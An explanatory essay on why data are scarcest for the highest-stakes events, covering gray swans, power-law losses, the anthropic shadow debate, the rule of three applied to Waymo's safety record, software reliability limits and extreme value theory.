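# When training data is scarcest exactly where the stakes are highest

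## What counts as a rare, an unprecedented and a novel event

A machine learning program derives its predictions from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Statisticians do much the same when they estimate the chance of a flood from past river levels. Both methods work best with many examples, but severe floods, market crashes and new kinds of failure in AI systems leave few, and sometimes none until the damage is done. A system can therefore have an excellent track record and still be unprepared for the cases with the highest stakes, meaning those where an error would cause the greatest loss.

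Much can depend on a few missing examples. Suppose that weather damage costs a city one unit of money on an ordinary day, and that one day in 10,000 is a disaster costing 100,000 units. Over 10,000 days, a little more than 27 years, the city can expect to pay 9,999 units for the ordinary days and 100,000 for the single disaster.

| Kind of day | Number of days | Cost per day | Total cost | Share of days | Share of loss |
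|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,999 | 1 | 9,999 | 99.99% | 9% |
| Disaster | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| Together | 10,000 | | 109,999 | 100% | 100% |

A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome, and its tail holds the rare, extreme values, here a single kind of day, the disaster. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100,000, or almost exactly 11 units a day. If the days are independent, ten years of daily records have about a 69% chance (0.9999 to the power 3,650) of containing no disaster. Even with correct arithmetic, an analyst who had such records and no other knowledge would put the expected loss at 1 unit a day, an eleventh of the true figure.

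A learning system is usually in the analyst's position. During training, a program adjusts itself to fit a set of examples, and in deployment it is used on new cases. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the standard theory of learning from labeled examples assumes the same distribution at both stages. Even where that assumption holds, a finite set of examples can miss the tail, and the program must then extrapolate, or predict beyond the range of its examples. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, but only between −π and π, which is one full cycle. Outside that range the model has no examples and its predictions go wrong, even though the curve continues in the same pattern.

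### Three degrees of scarcity

A rare event is an event of a known kind that appears in the data, but seldom. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, sort datasets into four bands by frequency and call events "extremely rare" if they make up no more than 1% of the data. The city's disaster falls in that band, and so does an event a hundred times as common. The bands ignore severity, so paper breaks at a pulp mill appear alongside buildings damaged by a tsunami. A longer record will contain more rare events.

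A gray swan is an event that is possible and foreseeable in kind but absent from the record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes "plausible but unobserved extreme events". One example is a tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf. Nobody has ever observed one there, but the water is hot enough to support it. *Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) used simulated storms to estimate that a storm surge (a rise of the sea that the storm drives ashore) of about 4 meters has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking Dubai in any given year. Counting cyclones in the local record would give a chance of zero, so the estimate has to draw on knowledge of how cyclones form and what the air and sea around the Gulf are like.

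An event's absence from the record is weak evidence that it won't happen. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) imagines a levee planner who treats the worst flood on record as the limit and gives anything higher a probability of about zero, even though that flood was itself higher than every flood before it.

A gray swan that occurs and can be measured on a scale becomes a record-breaking event, meaning that it exceeds every earlier value at that place or in that series. In the summer of 2021 the temperature at Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 5.2 °C above a record that had stood since 1941. Not every record-breaking event was a gray swan beforehand, however. Lin and Emanuel do not call Hurricane Katrina a gray swan, although in 2005 it produced the highest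 surge flooding on record in the United States, about 10 meters, because several studies had anticipated its effect on New Orleans. They do not call Hurricane Sandy one either. In 2012 Sandy set a record at the southern tip of Manhattan for surge and tide together, but its surge alone, 2.8 meters, was well below the 4.0 meters of a hurricane in 1821. Their usage is stricter than the bare definition because it excludes events that people could have expected from experience.

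A novel event is of a kind that nobody had described before it happened. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who use the wheel as an example. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the probability of its invention, because anyone able to describe it well enough to do so would already have invented it. A table of past events can show a zero for cyclones in the Persian Gulf, but it can't have a column for a kind of event that nobody has described.

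### Hard cases

In July 2021, floods on the Ahr and other tributaries of the Rhine killed almost 200 people. The flow was up to four times larger than anything in the region's records, so the flood was a gray swan by local data. In *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) examined whether it would still have counted as one if data from similar catchments elsewhere were included. (A catchment is the area that drains into a river.) They gathered yearly flood peaks from 8,023 gauging stations across Europe and identified 510 recent floods that were surprising by local data. For each, they drew a curve above the largest floods measured in similar catchments up to the year before the surprising flood. The surprising flood lay below the curve in 95.5% of cases. The Ahr peaked at 0.80 cubic meters per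 second per square kilometer of catchment, below the curve's value of 1.57, which was based on rivers as distant as the Timiș in Romania and the Maritsa in Bulgaria.

The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the curve marks a possible worst case. For the Ahr, that is almost double the actual flood, and a flood can stay below such a high limit even if no one had much reason to expect it. Still, the comparison changes the Ahr flood from an event absent from the local record to one that is merely rare in the European record. Extending a record back in time can have the same effect. Kelder and colleagues note that the Ahr also flooded severely in 1804 and 1910, and that Durham in northern England, which in 2023 had its hottest June since 1940, had Junes at least 1 °C hotter in 1826 and 1846. Whether an event is "unprecedented" therefore depends on the record, which needs to be specified.

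An event can also fall outside the historical record without being large. In October 2021, floods struck southwestern Nepal outside the usual monsoon season and killed more than 120 people. Floods are common in Nepal, but nobody had prepared for them in October, and the warning systems were not ready.

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar things are the hardest cases to classify. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that falter when they come up behind a trailer carrying traffic lights. Trailers and traffic lights are both common, and anyone could describe the two together, so the scene is at most a gray swan. But if a street contains 1,000 kinds of object, there are 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three, and nobody lists them all. Whether a particular combination counts as a new kind of event depends on how finely one divides kinds. The answer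 makes little practical difference to the people who build the car, because a case that anyone could have described but nobody did is about as hard to prepare for as a new one.

Before the mortgage crisis of 2007, lenders could count how often individual borrowers defaulted, but even a million loans from calm years included no example of a general collapse. According to Lehman and colleagues, the error was to assume that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, with very many borrowers defaulting at once.

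Taleb applies the best-known term in the field, "black swan", to events that fall outside what a person can expect and model, and that have large consequences. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. September 11, he writes, was a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. The term therefore describes an observer's surprise, and an event can qualify however rare or common it is, if the observer knows little enough. Taleb uses "gray swan" for a large, rare deviation that is still consistent with the statistics. Lin and Emanuel use the same term in nearly the opposite sense, for a storm that history alone would not predict.

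Others use the words more loosely or try to define them numerically. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Norm*, call the 1987 stock-market crash a black swan. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) proposes a "blackness" score that measures how far an event exceeds what earlier ones imply. By that score, September 11 and the First World War are black, while the 1987 crash and, surprisingly, the Second World War are only gray. Taleb holds that such an objective model is impossible and misses the point, because people have different information. September 11 is a strong argument for his view, since the terrorists knew the attacks were coming. If he is right, the term is of little use for sorting data.

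### Neighboring problems

Class imbalance means that one category has far fewer examples than another. It often accompanies scarcity, but Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, shows that they are different problems. He compares a data set of 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples with one of 10 positive and 1,000 negative. The ratio is 1 to 100 in both. Weiss calls the uneven ratio relative rarity and the shortage of examples absolute rarity. Ten thousand examples may be enough to learn from if the program gives them sufficient weight, but reweighting cannot make up for having only ten. A large category can also contain a rare subgroup. For example, a hospital may have thousands of patients on file under "sick" but only a handful with botulism.

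Distribution shift is a change in the process that produces the data, so that past data no longer represent the present. The new conditions need not be rare. A self-driving car trained only on American roads would meet traffic on the left throughout Britain, where examples are easy to collect. Among extreme events, however, shift and scarcity compound each other. Lin and Emanuel estimated how often extreme storm surges would strike Tampa, Florida, as the climate warms under a high-emissions scenario. A surge expected once in 10,000 years in the climate of 1980–2005 would be expected once in 700 to 2,500 years by the late twenty-first century, depending on the climate model. Even exact odds from the old climate would therefore be too low by a factor of 4 to 14.

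Noisy data exist but are inaccurate. Valdenegro-Toro's examples are a photograph taken in poor light and labels that people have assigned by mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but two or three are too few for that. Extreme cases are also often measured badly. Bertola and colleagues note that in a very large flood some of the water may go around the gauge, so the most valuable number in the series is also among the least reliable.

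Knightian uncertainty, in which no probability can be given, is named after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual for anyone to form such a group. Scarcity and uncertainty often coincide, as one would expect from his distinction, but people can know the probability of an event they have never seen. For example, they can calculate that a fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of landing heads 20 times in a row. Knight himself allowed that uniqueness does not matter where one can calculate a real probability.

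Even plentiful data does not guarantee that an event can be given a probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers. Before every turn, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each lever's chance of paying out, to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. Even a thousand past turns are therefore not a reliable guide to the next. The player can still reason from the limits. A cautious player will pull the second lever, even after a long run of wins on the first, because the second lever's chance cannot fall below 0.4.

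Some economists deny that the category exists. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, thought Knight's distinction invalid and held that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". This objection has some force for gray swans. The estimate for Dubai is rough, but it is a probability, and Lin and Emanuel hold that predicting such a storm is of practical use only with a probability attached. The objection is harder to apply to novel events because it covers only "conceivable" ones. A planner can assign a 1% probability to "something that nobody has thought of", and it may be wise to do so. But without a description of the event, the planner cannot estimate how large the loss would be, and so cannot calculate an expected loss.

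## Why data tend to be thin where losses are large

In the example of the city, one day in 10,000 brought 91% of the loss, but only because the example set the figures that way. To show that real hazards follow the same pattern takes an argument with four premises:

1. Severe events are rarer than mild ones.
2. As severity rises, the loss per event grows faster than the frequency of events falls.
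3. A person or program needs examples of a kind of event in order to learn about it.
4. Nothing else can replace those examples.

If all four are true, we know least about the events that matter most. Data on severe events are thin because such events are rare, and this gap matters because losses grow steeply with severity. If losses did not grow so steeply, a city would still know little about its worst storms, but that would matter less because the ordinary gales it knew well would cause more total damage.

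### Whether the largest events do most of the damage

Among hazards that vary in size, from floods to wars, small events are usually much more common than large ones. On average, the Earth has 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 a year and 15,000 of magnitude 4, according to EarthScope's *A popular earthquake figure gets a major update*. But severe outcomes are not always rarer than mild ones. Rabies, for example, kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, so doctors who treat it see far more deaths than recoveries.

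The largest events account for most of the loss only if damage rises with size faster than frequency falls. Suppose both follow power laws, with the number of events larger than size s proportional to s^(−a) and the damage from each event proportional to s^b. Events between 10s and 100s are then 10^a times rarer than events between s and 10s, but each does 10^b times as much damage, so their combined damage is 10^(b−a) times as large. If b exceeds a, each such tenfold band of sizes does more damage than the one below it, and the largest events dominate the total. If a exceeds b, small events dominate, and if the two are equal, every band contributes the same amount.

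Earthquakes are a convenient example because seismologists have measured both quantities. For each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about 10 times less frequent and release about 32 times more energy. *How Often Do Earthquakes Occur?* (IRIS, 2025) rounds the 32 to 30. If s is the energy released, a is about 2/3, because 32 to the power 2/3 is about 10. If we also use energy to measure damage, b is 1. The condition then holds, and each step up in magnitude adds about 3.2 times as much energy as the step below. The table applies this rule to EarthScope's yearly averages.

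| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Energy of each (magnitude 4 = 1) | Energy of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15,000 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 32 | 47,000 |
| 6 | 150 | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| 7 | 15 | 32,000 | 474,000 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of these earthquakes are magnitude 7, but they release 69% of the energy. The energy is even more concentrated at higher magnitudes. IRIS's *Great Earthquakes* attributes nearly half of the world's seismic moment (a measure of energy release) between 1906 and 2006 to three earthquakes, in Chile in 1960, Alaska in 1964 and Sumatra in 2004.

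Energy is a poor measure of harm, however. The Chilean earthquake, the largest ever recorded, killed 1,655 people and the Alaskan one 130, while the Sumatran one killed more than 280,000, according to USGS's *10 largest earthquakes ever recorded*. The 2010 Haiti earthquake had a magnitude of only 7.0 and killed 222,570, according to the *Annual Disaster Statistical Review 2010*. Haiti's buildings were badly constructed. *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (Jo and Ko, 2014) explains that damage depends on the hazard, on the people and property in its path, and on how vulnerable they are.

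Letting s stand for the loss itself, such as the number of deaths, avoids this difficulty. Then b is 1 by definition, and the largest events dominate if a is less than 1. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to the deadliest events in several databases. Converted to the a used here, their results are all below 1: about 0.5 for deaths in earthquakes, 0.6 for wars since 1816, 0.65 for storms and 0.8 for miscellaneous accidents. When a is 0.5, disasters 100 times as deadly are only 10 times rarer.

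Yearly death tolls can therefore vary far more than the number of disasters. In 2009, 335 natural disasters killed 10,655 people worldwide, according to the *Annual Disaster Statistical Review 2009*. In 2010, 385 disasters killed over 297,000 people, three-quarters of them in Haiti.

The condition fails for some hazards. For terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2005, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an estimate of a between 1.4 and 1.5, which implies that small attacks together killed more people than large ones. But over shorter periods the estimates ranged from 0.75 to 1.75, on both sides of the dividing line. Whether the condition holds can also depend on which losses are counted. Jo and Ko's figures for American tornadoes imply an a of about 0.5 for damage to property and crops and about 1 for deaths and injuries, so the worst tornadoes dominate the damage but not the casualties.

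Insurance losses are consistent with this pattern, even though most come from what insurers call "secondary perils", such as floods, thunderstorms and wildfires, rather than "primary perils", such as hurricanes and earthquakes. The reinsurer Swiss Re found that secondary perils caused 92% of the $107 billion in insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2025, and Carbon Brief's *How wildfires and storms drove insurance losses in 2025* gives an average of 56% for 2015–24. But the category includes large disasters, such as the fires that destroyed parts of Los Angeles. Risk & Insurance's *Natural Catastrophe Insured Losses Hit $107 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was low because no major hurricane struck the United States, which Swiss Re put down to luck. Swiss Re thinks losses in a peak year could reach $320 billion.

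When a is below 1, the formula gives an infinite average loss unless there is a limit on the size of the largest event. There always is one, even if it is only the number of people alive, but the average depends heavily on where the limit lies. With an a of 0.5, a limit 100 times higher makes the average loss about 10 times higher. The expected loss therefore depends largely on the worst event that could happen, which usually nobody has recorded.

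### High stakes with plenty of data

Road crashes kill more than a million people worldwide every year, and heart attacks kill several million. The stakes for the victims are extremely high, yet hospitals, insurers and the police have enormous numbers of records of both. The number of examples of an event depends on its rate multiplied by the number of separate opportunities for it to occur. A fatal crash is very rare per mile, but people drive enough miles to fill a large database with them. There are more than a billion vehicles but only one global financial system, so a rate that produces plenty of road crashes could produce no financial crises to study.

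Road deaths also come one or a few at a time. No single crash makes up a noticeable share of the yearly total, so knowledge of common crashes covers most of the loss.

High stakes therefore do not always mean scarce data, but within a single hazard for which b exceeds a, the events that cause most of the loss have the fewest examples. This is true of wars, storms and earthquakes. It does not follow that deadlier hazards have thinner records than less deadly ones.

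### How high stakes can thin the record

Data on large losses are scarce partly because rare events produce few examples, and partly because people try hardest to prevent the events they fear most.

A safety measure prevents the kind of failure its designers learned from. Suppose engineers study 100 crashes of a self-driving car and eliminate the causes of 90. The improved car will crash only 10 times over the same distance, so it must travel ten times as far to produce another 100 crashes. Most of the old data now describe faults the car no longer has, and the remaining faults are probably the ones the engineers found hardest to understand. Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a safer vehicle meets fewer critical events, which makes further improvement harder to learn.

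Protection can also make the remaining losses larger. A levee that holds back every flood up to five meters removes from the record the small losses that people could have learned from. If people then build houses behind it, a rare six-meter flood will do more damage than it would have done to open fields.

When prevention succeeds, the data don't show what would have happened without it. In a well-known case from medical machine learning, a program learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most recovered. The records were accurate, but they contained few examples of what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. If a hospital had used the program to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that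 made those patients look safe. More data from the same hospitals would not have corrected the error, because their doctors would have kept treating asthmatic patients the same way.

People also adapt to predictions. When they evacuate a coast because of a hurricane forecast, a violent storm enters the record with a low death toll, and a naive reader might conclude that violent storms are fairly harmless. Traders likewise change their behavior in response to market models. Slower adjustments also affect the data. Jo and Ko note that some people settle away from hazards, while others accept the risk of a tsunami for the sake of a port or good fishing. Past losses therefore partly reflect where people chose to live, and those choices can change.

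Finally, victims may leave no record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates this survivorship bias with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not have been in the group. If the researcher had instead picked the ten at random in their youth and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

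### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the idea of survivorship bias to humanity as a whole. Nobody can find a catastrophe that killed everyone in the Earth's recent past, because nobody would have survived to find it. They call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes the most destructive events look rarer than they are.

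In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a vast volcanic eruption occurs during one stretch of the past with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. They set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Out of 100 planets like the Earth, 50 would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 50 would have one, and the inhabitants would survive on only five. People would then find an eruption in their past on five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11. The true probability, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. In general, this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly cause extinction, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

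Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates come from traces on Earth. They also use it to challenge a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays produce more violent collisions than any machine, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that observers would find their own planet intact no matter how often such collisions destroyed planets.

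Thomas argues that the bias does not exist. Survival is evidence that the danger is low, and long survival is strong evidence. Suppose a planet's inhabitants again have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, but history runs for 22 periods. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, they have about 1 chance in 500,000 of lasting that long. If it is 1 in 11, they have about a 15% chance. Survivors should therefore start out expecting a low rate. But they probably had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, which is a reason to adjust the observed frequency upward. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long enough history the observed frequency is a fair estimate.

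The mathematics is easiest to see in Thomas's example of a man who tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog watches and may bark after each head. Heads correspond to eruptions and barks to extinctions. After n tosses the man has seen k heads, and the dog has not barked. If p is the coin's chance of heads and q is the dog's chance of staying silent after a head, the probability of this outcome is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k. The last factor does not contain p, so the best estimate of p is k/n, as it would be without the dog.

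Ćirković and colleagues use the same form of formula when they extend their model to several disasters, so the dispute is less about the mathematics than about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could certainly count humanity's survival as evidence of a low rate of disasters, and Thomas sees no relevant fact that she knows and a human doesn't. The weakest point in Thomas's argument is probably the assumption that the ordinary rules of probability apply even when an event determines how many observers will ever exist. Some philosophers think such cases need different rules.

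Even so, Thomas's argument seems stronger. The figure of 5.5 is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5, whereas a risk analyst knows what the survivors found and wants to estimate P. A record with no catastrophes can still mislead, because the observed frequency is zero, the lowest possible value, and so is probably too low. The same is true of the observed frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The ordinary shortage of examples explains this without any anthropic shadow.

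### Whether anything can replace the examples

Learning needs examples, but it is doubtful that they must be examples of the very event in question. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and few learners have a serious crash in that time. Learners manage this because they already have years of experience with moving objects, slippery surfaces and other people. Liu and Feng suggest that AI models trained on very broad data might similarly make up for missing examples.

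The main objection to the argument is to its last premise, because scientific laws and analogous cases can stand in for examples. Lin and Emanuel estimated the risk of a storm surge in Dubai from the physics of cyclones, and hydrologists can use flood records from similar rivers elsewhere. Ćirković and colleagues themselves accept that the anthropic shadow hardly affects estimates of the chance that a black hole will strike the Earth, because those estimates come from what astronomers know about the stars in this part of the galaxy. They also note that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than crater counts for estimating the impact risk.

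People learned these laws from examples too, mostly mild ones, and a law or an analogy may fail in extreme cases. This supports the premise only weakly for asteroids, since gravity acts on large rocks the same way it acts on small ones. It supports the premise more strongly for markets and AI systems, because nobody has found a comparable law for how traders act in a panic or how a program responds to a situation unlike any in its training.

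## How much evidence a small probability needs

Where no law or analogy can replace the missing examples, people often rely on a track record. If a system has run for years without a disaster, they conclude that disasters are rare. The lower the failure rate they want to claim, the longer the record must be, and the rates that matter on roads and in aircraft require a very long one.

### The rule of three

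Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of failing. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can claim a death rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%. The numerator rises from 3.0 with no failures to 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

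The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed before the trials.

In the city example, ten years of records without a disaster give an upper bound of 3/3,650, or about 1 in 1,200, on the daily probability of a disaster. The true probability was 1 in 10,000. An analyst who used the rule would put the expected loss between 1 and 83 units a day, a range that at least includes the correct value of 11. The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude about how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer.

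### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The distance is about 275 million miles, which by the rule of three is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

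This is the easiest test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, researchers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same three tests need only 3.9 million, 125 million and 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. (Rarity also makes training less reliable, as Liu and Feng show, but that is a separate problem.)

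Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost as far as the easiest test requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure for 2013.

Waymo cars had, however, been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit another vehicle, which then struck an empty Waymo waiting in traffic (NBC Bay Area). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo analyzed, when a car hit a man crossing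 the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (FOX 4, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). In late August, Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* put the total at three fatal collisions, with the Waymo at fault in none of them. That total may have changed since. In November, a crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026).

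A fair comparison with the human death rate has to include crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause, because the human rate includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Excluding these crashes would reduce Waymo's count of deaths to zero. Waymo's own analysis includes these crashes and classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved.

The table compares Waymo's record with what would be expected of human drivers over the same distance. The first two rows follow from Waymo's published rates. The third uses the national figure of 1.09, which is only a rough benchmark because it includes driving on highways and in the countryside. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the human figures.

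| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 15% to 21% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 1% to 15% |
| Deaths | about 3 | 2 | 8% to 244% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate would still be almost four times Waymo's. Researchers outside the company have found a similar difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than with human drivers.

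Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. Its record includes two deaths, and human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance. Those figures are compatible with a death rate far below that of human drivers or more than twice theirs. The evidence on serious crashes is stronger, because Waymo had three and human drivers would have had about 58.

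A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But both arguments assume that whatever prevents common crashes also prevents fatal ones. They would fail if the cars had a rare fault that killed people without first injuring many others.

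The rule of three also assumes that all trials are alike. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and the comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. The record is therefore weaker evidence about a new version, or about winter in Denver, than you would expect from the number of miles.

With three deaths, the upper bound will fall below 1.09 at about 711 million miles if nobody else dies. At five million miles a week, Waymo would reach that mileage less than two years after June 2026. A large commercial service can therefore gather in a few years the evidence that would take a test fleet decades. But this evidence comes only after the public has shared the roads with the cars, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to allow them there in the first place.

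### Failure rates too small to test

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

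Fixing each fault as it is found and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli made such projections with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on a trend fitted to a handful of faults holding for dozens more.

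Another common approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails independently once in 1,000 flights, all three will fail together only once in a billion flights. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm the independence by experiment, because that would require observing joint failures, which should be as rare as failures of the finished system. Programmers may also find the same parts of a problem difficult and make similar mistakes.

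The number of trials needed is what limits testing, so a system that acts rarely can be an exception. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect a failure in about 1.3 years even at the one-in-a-billion standard. A flight control system, however, processes ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

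Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Theirs is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. Suppose an assessor initially regards all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees the system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand, and even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

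An assessor who starts with more confidence can end with more, but little of it will come from the tests. If a program has to run for a million hours and the tests last a thousand, nearly all the confidence must come from other evidence, such as the quality of the design process or the record of similar programs. This evidence is useful, but it is hard to convert into a number as small as one in a billion. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim "with scientific justification are relatively modest".

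None of this means that aircraft software is unsafe. A program can be good enough without anyone being able to prove it by testing.

### Extreme value theory

The rule of three treats each trial as a success or a failure. But floods, storm surges and financial losses vary in size, and the moderately large ones give some information about the very large ones. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses this information to extrapolate into the tail of the distribution.

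One method uses block maxima. The analyst divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. If the blocks are long enough, the maxima from a wide range of processes follow approximately the same family of distributions, called the generalized extreme value distribution. The probability that a year's maximum is no higher than z is

exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

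Here μ is the location, which moves the distribution up or down, and σ is the scale, which stretches it. The shape parameter, ξ, determines how quickly the tail thins. If ξ is negative, there is an upper limit that no value can exceed. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)), and the probability of extreme values falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law whose exponent, the a of the previous section, is 1/ξ. The exponent of about 0.5 that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found for earthquake deaths therefore corresponds to a shape of about 2.

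Engineers usually express the result as a return level. The 1,000-year level is the height that the maximum has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in any given year. Despite the name, a structure that stands for 50 years has about a 5% chance of facing something higher. For a return period of T years, the level is

μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

or μ − σ × ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when the shape is zero. The table gives the levels for a location of 0 and a scale of 1.

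| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 years | 4.6 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 years | 6.9 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| 10,000 years | 9.2 | 15.1 | 49.5 |

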